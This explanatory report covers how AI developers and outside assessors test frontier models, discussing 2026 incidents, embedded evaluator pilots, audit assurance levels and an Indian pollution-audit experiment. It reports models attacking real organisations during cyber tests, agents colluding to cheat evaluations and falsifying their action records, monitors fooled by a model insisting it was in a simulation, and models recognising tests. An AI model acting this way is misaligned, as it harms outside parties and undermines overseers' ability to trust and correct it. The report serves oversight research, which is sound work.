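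Anthropic began searching its own records in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations during exercises built by Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm.

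A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, so these models didn't have to break out. Neither company knew, and the instructions stated that there was no access. According to Anthropic, it might have helped to test every route to the internet beforehand, watch the logs during the tests, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything.

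The faulty environments were also poor tests. In two of the three exercises, the model had trouble reaching the practice target and searched elsewhere. A low score on either exercise would have reflected the network settings more than the model's ability.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access during a cyber exercise. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise in July, with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm. A vigilant volunteer helped prevent it by rejecting malicious code that a model had submitted to a public software project.

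AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the model wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But some models misbehaved even with correct instructions. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Monitoring designed for the exercise might have stopped them much sooner.

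There was a reasonable argument for allowing internet access, since real attackers have it and a model without its usual tools may look less dangerous than it is. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, added live monitoring and tighter network controls, and was ready to resume most testing by 1 October.

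Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, state which systems the model may access, and have a monitor that can end the evaluation.

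These requirements are sensible, but they come from one developer, Anthropic, which can insist on them because it decides who gets its unreleased models. No public authority in the four jurisdictions appears to inspect test environments routinely, although an accreditation body could examine them as part of a laboratory's facilities. METR, which agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, also did an initial scan of its own past evaluations and found no evidence that models had hacked outsiders.

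### Checking the record of a test

A question-and-answer test produces a list of short replies. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and the tester had to work out from a very long transcript what the model did and why. Both the software that searches these transcripts and the people who interpret them can make mistakes.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling records for METR, along with a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but it relies heavily on Claude to judge Anthropic's own models.

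Anthropic also changed its interpretation of why the models had attacked real systems. In July it wrote that they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic regretted relying so much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

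Software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the most serious incident because the model repeatedly asserted that it was in a simulation. Monitors that can block actions during a run caught this behaviour. A tester who calibrated a judge only on ordinary answers could easily overlook such a weakness.

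Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. None had included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems. A more realistic test would bring back some of the risk that the new controls are meant to remove.

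AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that lets evaluators follow an agent's work and compare their interpretation with the transcript. AISI describes it as a way to decide what needs closer investigation. Other people could also use it to check an evaluator's conclusions if the evaluator or developer shares the transcript.

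## What outside assessors are allowed to see and test

Developers usually decide whether outside assessors may read test transcripts, and they control most of the other evidence. Until 2026, most outside assessors sent questions to a nearly finished model over the internet and learned little about how the company used it. Some developers have since let small outside teams work in their offices, where the teams can check safeguards that customers never see.

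### The scope of self-assessment and independent assessment

A developer's staff can examine anything the company has, but they may not look in the right place. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of the activity of its internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. But the monitors that read models' reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026. Anthropic checks its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but it hasn't measured how well the checks work, and some bad exercises got through.

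Outside assessors see what a contract, agreement or law lets them see, and their job is often limited. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors who test a model's safety with a different method from the developer's, to check whether the developer's conclusion holds. Others only review the developer's work. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking. The retraining was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. Such reviewers can find faults in the method, but they depend on the developer's test runs.

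| | Developer | Hired auditor or evaluator | Government institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased model | Yes | If the contract allows it | By agreement | China: through test accounts. EU: normally only after release |
| Version without safeguards | Yes | Sometimes | By agreement | EU: can demand it |
| Weights and internal workings | Yes | Rarely | By agreement | EU: can demand access |
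| Training records | Yes | If the contract allows it, or if an Illinois audit needs them | By agreement | China: the provider's filing. EU: can demand documents |
| Live systems and staff | Yes | In a few pilots | By agreement | EU: no power to enter premises to check a model |

### From the public chatbot to the developer's offices

An assessor with an ordinary account can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice or whether a known jailbreak still works. This access adds almost no risk for the developer, because its customers have the same access. But testing can begin only after release, and the assessor may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The developer might also mistake the tests for misuse and suspend the account.

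An assessor with access to an unreleased model, usually through an API, can report problems in time for the developer to fix them before release. The developer may also share checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that looked for deception and sabotage and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints. The developer has to trust the assessor's security, because anyone who steals the assessor's access key can use a model that hasn't been fully checked. Charnock and colleagues point out that stolen keys can stay valid for months.

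Testing a version of the model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who got past them. Suppose this version gives useful answers to 70 out of 100 difficult questions about making a pathogen, while the safeguarded version answers 3. The assessor then knows that the model has a dangerous capability and that the safeguards are the main thing containing it. METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have both tested such versions. A leak of one would be especially harmful, and the sandbox failures of 2026 showed that such models can do damage during testing.

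Assessors can answer some questions only with access to a model's weights and the calculations it makes as it responds. One reason is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. As OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent, according to Charnock and colleagues. A model that behaves well only because it detects a possible test could pass and then misbehave in use. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants evaluators to have this "white-box" access, so that they can look for signs of test detection that don't appear in the model's writing, and alter its internal state to see whether its behaviour changes.

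Training records can show how a model came to behave as it does. A model may begin to scheme, or covertly pursue a goal of its own, halfway through training and later learn to phrase its reasoning more innocently. The final version might then show no trace of the problem. An assessor with the checkpoints and training exercises could work out when the behaviour appeared and what rewarded it. But this access would expose some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and an attacker who got in through the assessor's connection might copy the weights or plant a backdoor.

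The deepest access is to the developer's live systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Only someone who can see those controls in use can tell whether anyone would notice an agent tampering with a safety test. This access also gives the developer less control over what the evaluator learns. Employees may mention worries they have never raised with their managers, and a court could order the evaluator to hand over records. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

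Assessors sometimes get a later kind of access without an earlier one. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked inside OpenAI in July and August 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They could question OpenAI about its data and read agents' transcripts, but they couldn't query the model involved.

### What an auditor may conclude at each assurance level

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit depends on trusting the developer. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at the higher levels they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

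Suppose a developer claims that no agent can reach the weights of its unreleased models without setting off an alert. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that the developer's records and some tests of one system support the claim. An AAL-2 auditor would see more confidential information and look beyond that system. After checking access logs and interviewing engineers, this auditor might conclude that the claim holds for the company's main operations, assuming nobody had falsified the logs.

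At AAL-3, the auditor would test more of those assumptions but could not completely rule out a determined deception. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to affect the conclusion, such as the developer hiding a second set of computers.

AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues think that audits of frontier AI should generally start there. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for both technical and organisational reasons.

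The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would stop developers from calling both a two-week test and a six-month investigation "independently audited". The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, so an AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that a company's safeguards are bad.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In such an assessment, outsiders work inside the developer's systems for a period, usually in its offices. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to systems and information, and that its staff answered questions throughout.

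Rein was checking a report Anthropic had published on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. The report relied partly on this monitoring. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, including gaps in what the monitors covered and reliable ways to fool them. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored. According to METR, none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the report's main claims.

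Rein judged that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but that any single attack had a much better chance of getting through. The agents of the time were poor at inventing attacks, partly because they knew little about how the monitoring worked. Their weakness is only moderately reassuring, because later models may know more.

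Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report. Only some of Rein's colleagues at METR received a copy, and theirs was redacted, so most of them couldn't check the evidence. The public got a short summary in March and more detail in May, in an appendix to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that the larger report omits some supporting context without marking each omission. METR states that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but METR has little reason to protect Anthropic here after publishing so many of Anthropic's weaknesses.

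The larger report covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and had staff fill in a detailed questionnaire about how the models were used and monitored. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without any human knowing. This method let METR compare four companies, which Rein couldn't do from inside one of them. But a questionnaire depends on honest and well-informed answers, whereas Rein could test the systems directly.

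### How an embedded assessment works

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors combine evidence from the developer's systems, staff and documents. For example, a company's policy might require a person to review every serious alert within an hour. The assessor could have an agent do something harmless that should trigger an alert, and time the response. The alert log might show an average response time of 40 minutes. An engineer might then explain that alerts on Friday night wait until Monday and that the average excludes weekends. An assessor who read only the policy and the log would probably miss this.

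At a minimum, Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine how developers monitor their internal agents, how they restrict what the agents can reach, and whether the models remain aligned during training and use. The METR pilot mostly covered monitoring. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the restrictions, and developers may be reluctant to allow one because the details would help an attacker.

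They also want assessors to stay permanently. An assessor who leaves after three weeks can't check whether a repair still works months later. Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and American bank examiners are continuously present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. However, inspectors who share an office with a company's staff for years may become too friendly with them. Colleagues outside the company could review their findings to reduce this risk.

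If assessors can't be present permanently, the timing of their visits matters. A developer that chooses when to invite them may do so when it expects good results. A fixed schedule avoids this but gives the company time to prepare. Surprise visits, which are normal in food and drug inspection, would show more of how the company normally works, but they would be awkward to arrange at a company that has to vet visitors and give them special laptops.

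### Promises and pilots

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise of "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

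| Date | Assessor and developer | Team and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | METR at Anthropic | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | A small team, six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in |
| October 2026 (published) | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
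| November 2026 (announced) | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors |
| November 2026 (announced) | Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

The October exercise, listed among METR's publications, also found several new vulnerabilities. Two developers had let outsiders attack their monitoring, and both times the outsiders found weaknesses the developer had missed. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that a few weeks of such access are worthwhile.

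NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the OpenAI pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House safety pact, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. Starting with narrow access and widening it later may be sensible, but OpenAI should either provide the access it promised or explain what has changed.

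Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo's team will work under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers who know that Apollo couldn't see a particular training run won't assume the run was fine.

### The open letter and California's experts

The main public statement of what assessors want is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

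- Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company can't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
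- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from the private data of customers and other third parties.

The METR pilot would not have met all of these conditions, because it had one evaluator and most of METR couldn't read the report. OpenAI's pilot fits the second condition well, because it includes four organisations with different specialities, but its access restrictions seem to fall short of the last condition.

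In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the forum's twelve member organisations rely on money from the effective altruism movement and share personnel with one another and with the industry. Under the letter, evaluators may not belong to a developer or do other significant business with one, but they need only disclose and mitigate other conflicts. Three organisations with the same main donor could therefore meet its requirements.

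California may turn some of these ideas into law. On 23 September, Governor Gavin Newsom named four experts to advise on changes to the state's AI safety laws: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Reich had signed the open letter in a personal capacity. One option under consideration was to make frontier developers embed independent third parties to verify their safety frameworks, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

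The resulting report came out on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency produced it in consultation with the experts and the state's emergency services office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. It could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

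Testing during training would require access to unfinished models, so this plan goes well beyond Illinois's audits, in which the auditor may never have access to a model. The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

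### Time, confidentiality and model updates

Assessors with good access can still have too little time to use it well. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to get through, far more than a human team could examine properly in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The transcripts were also missing around 10 per cent of the activity of the agents under investigation. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed, those agents had used techniques that falsified the record of their actions.

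Before an assessment begins, the developer and the assessor normally agree on what the assessor may reveal. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of possible terms:

| What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The assessment puts no public pressure on the developer |
| That an assessment took place | Readers may assume that the developer did well |
| A summary of the findings | Readers can't judge the evidence |
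| A detailed report | It takes more work and could expose weaknesses or trade secrets |

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but the assessor would control the text and say whether the removals affected the conclusions. Amodei has proposed similar limits on redaction, under which Anthropic could remove material such as commercial secrets or legally privileged information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

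Existing terms can be much looser. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR and Redwood Research still published a detailed report that discussed the significance of the redactions, so OpenAI didn't use this right to suppress everything, but a developer facing a more damaging report might. Some agreements could include a clause that lets the developer block publication altogether. Such clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but the public would then mostly hear about the assessments that went well.

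Developers also want time to respond before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first. This is reasonable, since a description of a gap in the monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit it and could even end up in the training data of later models. A fixed deadline would prevent a developer from delaying publication by prolonging the repair.

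Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, an assessor might conclude that a customer service agent can't leak company files as long as it has no access to email. If the developer later gives it an email account, customers should no longer rely on the finding. Subjects that change more slowly, such as how senior managers make safety decisions, can wait for a periodic review.

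### Security objections and secure access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A competitor could save years of work by learning how a company trains its models, and a visitor might pick up some of this knowledge without copying a file. The weights are an obvious target for thieves, and every organisation with access to them gives thieves another place to attack. Attackers targeted METR twice in 2026.

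Embedded assessment partly addresses this objection, because the assessor can work on the developer's computers without sending sensitive material over the internet. Other professions have well-tested rules for such visits. In American patent cases, lawyers read the other side's source code on a secured computer and take no copies away, and every inspection is logged. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read files on its systems but not change them.

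RUSI (2026), the British defence think tank that published Hurel and colleagues' framework, consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, to match types of access with their risks and possible protections. This is better than a single rule for every assessor, because someone who handles a model's weights probably needs an escort, while someone who sends questions to a public chatbot doesn't. For information too sensitive to show anyone, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise it for the auditor, which could work, though the auditor would have to trust the system's summary.

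Former assessors may take what they know to a rival company. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before assessors can work for one, similar to the rule that bars some senior American bank examiners from taking paid work from banks they have supervised for one year after leaving. With strict enough rules, they argue, an assessor could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor straight away.

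These precautions have drawbacks. An engineer may be less frank when a manager is escorting the assessor, and a developer that screens every page of notes can see which problems the assessor is pursuing. Where the rules forbid copying, as they may in an Illinois audit, developers could make the work easier to check with little extra effort by clearing a second person from the assessor's organisation to read everything on site. At Anthropic in March, that would have meant vetting one more METR employee.

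## Whether independent assessment is more credible than self-testing

The usual argument for outside assessors is that they have less reason than the developer to hide bad results, but this is true only if their income and future work don't depend on good results. Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on the honesty of AI assessors, but economists have run one on pollution auditors in India.

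### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. A factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

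The system had safeguards against dishonest auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who submitted inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, so auditors probably did not take some of the readings they reported.

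Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two heavily polluted regions. They chose half of the factories in each region at random and changed the audit rules for them in four ways:

- Each factory had to use an auditor picked at random.
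- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how well its readings matched the agency's.

The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the experiment, the agency also made unannounced visits to a random sample of them, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

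Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, many with readings just below it. Under the new rules, the share of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80 per cent. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about them.

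Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at factories under the new rules than at the others. The improvement therefore can't have come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some weaker, non-randomized evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year.

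### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that an outside audit can be worth very little when the client chooses and pays the auditor. It can't show that outside auditors are better than self-testing, because it compared outside auditors under two sets of rules and did not compare them with factories that measured their own pollution.

Illinois will let developers hire their own auditors. It bans fees that depend on the result, but even without such fees, an auditor in Gujarat had a reason to report false readings, because it could lose the next year's contract by being honest. Gujarat's old rules also limited how long a factory could keep the same auditor, which Illinois's rules do not.

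The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would assign auditors to developers and collect fees centrally, much like the first two changes in Gujarat. The Gujarat re-checks would be harder to copy because an AI assessor might complete only three assessments a year. A Gujarat auditor who falsified ten readings, each with a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, had about an 89 per cent chance of at least one visit. An AI assessor that softened one assessment would escape a re-check four times out of five if a second team repeated a random fifth of all assessments. A clearinghouse would probably have to repeat part of every assessment to deter dishonesty as effectively as the Gujarat re-checks did.

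Re-checks also work best when two honest testers would get the same answer. Pollution varies from week to week, but there is a legal limit and an accepted way to measure it. Two teams could honestly disagree about whether a model gives "substantial" or "limited" help with making a pathogen. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests. A second team could more easily re-check results from a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, as long as the developer kept a copy of the original model.

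Credit ratings provide some evidence about assessments that rest on judgement rather than measurement. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies rating the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Two honest experts can disagree about a credit rating, as they can about an AI risk assessment, which makes bias harder to detect in both.

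AI assessors have a stronger incentive to protect their reputations than Gujarat's auditors had. The regulator there barely read the audits because it didn't trust them, whereas METR publishes its work for specialists who would like to find mistakes in it. This should discourage assessors from fabricating results, though it does less to stop them from choosing an easier test or a more generous interpretation. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

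### Developers and outsiders on the same model

The most direct evidence would be test results from both a developer and an outsider on the same version of a model, but few such pairs are public. Some of the most informative cases are reviews in which an outsider examined the developer's argument and evidence. Two of these reviews concern Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In a report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic concluded that the chance that misaligned actions by the model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed after reading an unredacted version of the report. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It also suspected that the model might have undetected behaviours similar to those already found.

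Anthropic argued in another report that the same model, or a less capable one, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because of problems with its analytical rigour. METR had seen non-public material for this review too.

METR's objection doesn't mean the risk was high, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that an outside specialist with access to more of the evidence found the argument inadequate.

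In these reviews, METR disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning but did not report a different test score. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic came closer to an independent test, and the weaknesses it found didn't overturn the sabotage report's main claims. Together, the exercises suggest that Anthropic was roughly right about the risk of sabotage but more confident about automated research than its published evidence justified.

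OpenAI and outside investigators both examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which allows another comparison. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which it had carried out with a member of Redwood Research's staff. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to cooperate in cheating on a test, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the outside investigators added new details about how the agents communicated.

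Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal OpenAI team noticed a warning sign much earlier, when an agent used a message board in late May, and that OpenAI missed several chances to spot what was happening. No outside assessor was in a position to see that first sign. OpenAI's better view of its own systems was an advantage, but it did not prevent the attack.

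Three outsiders working for six days could not answer every important question. METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months, though a shorter one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

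METR was the main outside assessor in all of these cases. The cases are good evidence that METR can find things developers miss and is willing to disagree with developers publicly, but they are much weaker evidence about assessors with little AI experience, such as an accountancy firm that has only just started hiring AI researchers.

### Why there are so few pairs

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's model evaluations. METR published six reports between April 2025 and September 2026, five of them in partnership with the developer. The other covered two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen. Six is a small number, given that several companies each release several models a year.

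Government institutes have tested more models but publish less about each one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of testing, combines results to show how the best models are changing. This helps a minister judge whether models are getting better at hacking, but a trend across many models is a poor check on one developer's figure for one model. In the United States, secrecy around the federal framework makes comparisons even harder.

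The pairs that do become public may not be typical. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, recorded the terms OpenAI set for outside testers. Testers could publish without OpenAI's approval if they independently tested the public model after release. Testing before release was under a confidentiality agreement, so they needed approval to publish the results. METR did publish its full report, so OpenAI was evidently willing to approve some detailed reports.

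A developer's power to withhold approval could make its own tests look more accurate than they are, because the most embarrassing disagreements are the most likely to stay private. Assessors' preferences may make those tests look less accurate, because an assessor who spends a month confirming that a developer got everything right might put off writing the report in favour of more interesting work.

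Developers also have to publish enough about their own tests for anyone to make a comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their tests of o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for chemical and biological misuse. It compares the three reports, which were among the most detailed available, with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests.

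Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 40 per cent of a set of biology questions correctly, and an independent tester records 55 per cent for the same model. If the developer's report doesn't include the number of attempts the model had at each question, nobody can tell whether the developer made an error or gave the model fewer attempts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that exact replication may need a nearly identical model and full records of the prompts and scoring rules, which are often difficult to obtain. The forum's members could reduce this difficulty by keeping better records and sharing them.

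### Expertise, resources and honesty

Developers can afford to run large tests many times, and their engineers know how to get good performance from a new model. This advantage has grown as models have become more capable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and just asked them questions. To test an agent properly, an assessor may have to give it software tools, a realistic computer network and several hours to work.

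Outsiders can know more than the developer about a particular danger. A developer might employ excellent machine learning researchers but nobody who has worked with dangerous viruses. Outsiders may also find it easier to criticise an argument that the developer's staff have worked on for months. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes that reviewers commonly look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, citing only favourable results, or assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks. A reviewer can catch these without much computing power.

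Independent testers and developers can both miss a model's dangerous capabilities. An independent tester may lack the resources to get the model to perform well, and a developer may not try very hard because it has a conflict of interest. A finding that a model is dangerous is usually more credible than a finding that it isn't, whichever of them reports it, because a developer rarely gains by inventing a serious fault in its own product and an independent tester can often demonstrate the fault.

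Suppose, for illustration, that a developer finds 80 per cent of the serious flaws in its models but discloses only half of them, while an outsider with limited access finds 40 per cent and discloses them all. If neither reports flaws that don't exist, the public learns about 40 per cent of the flaws in both cases.

| Who tests the model | Share of flaws that become public | Chance that a model still has a flaw after a clean report |
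|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 20% |
| The developer alone | 40% | 13% |
| An outsider with limited access | 40% | 13% |
| Both, working separately | 64% | 8% |
| An outsider who reads all the developer's results and discloses every flaw | 80% | 5% |

With these numbers, an honest but poorly equipped outsider is no more useful to the public than a skilled but secretive developer. An honest outsider who can read everything the developer found is more useful than either, even without running any tests. Real error rates are unknown, and the last row assumes that the developer recorded its findings honestly. Still, the example suggests that letting outsiders read internal results may often be more valuable than paying them to repeat the tests.

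A developer can also do better work when it expects an outsider to read it. Anthropic noticed the gap in its first search for sandbox incidents while assembling records for METR, and it might not have looked again if it hadn't expected anyone else to see the files.

### Models that recognise tests

The numbers for two separate testers depend on the assumption that one might catch a flaw the other has missed. This assumption fails if the model recognises both tests and behaves well in both. If the two testers would disclose exactly the same flaws, the second clean report adds no information, and the chance of a remaining flaw stays at 13 per cent.

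METR uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, and recommended that Anthropic investigate it more deeply in Claude Opus 4.6. It weakens both self-assessment and independent assessment, because a model can recognize a test without knowing who is running it. An artificial task, a fictional company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave might reveal the test.

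Independent testers have a small advantage if they write new tests that don't resemble any the model was trained on. Developers have an advantage that may be larger, because they can study how the model behaves when customers or the company's own engineers use it. Independent testers need permission to see records of that use.

### Outsiders' own conflicts of interest

Many independent assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that this can make them financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. An assessor with twenty employees might have to lay off half of them if its largest client left, and its staff would know this even if no contract mentioned it.

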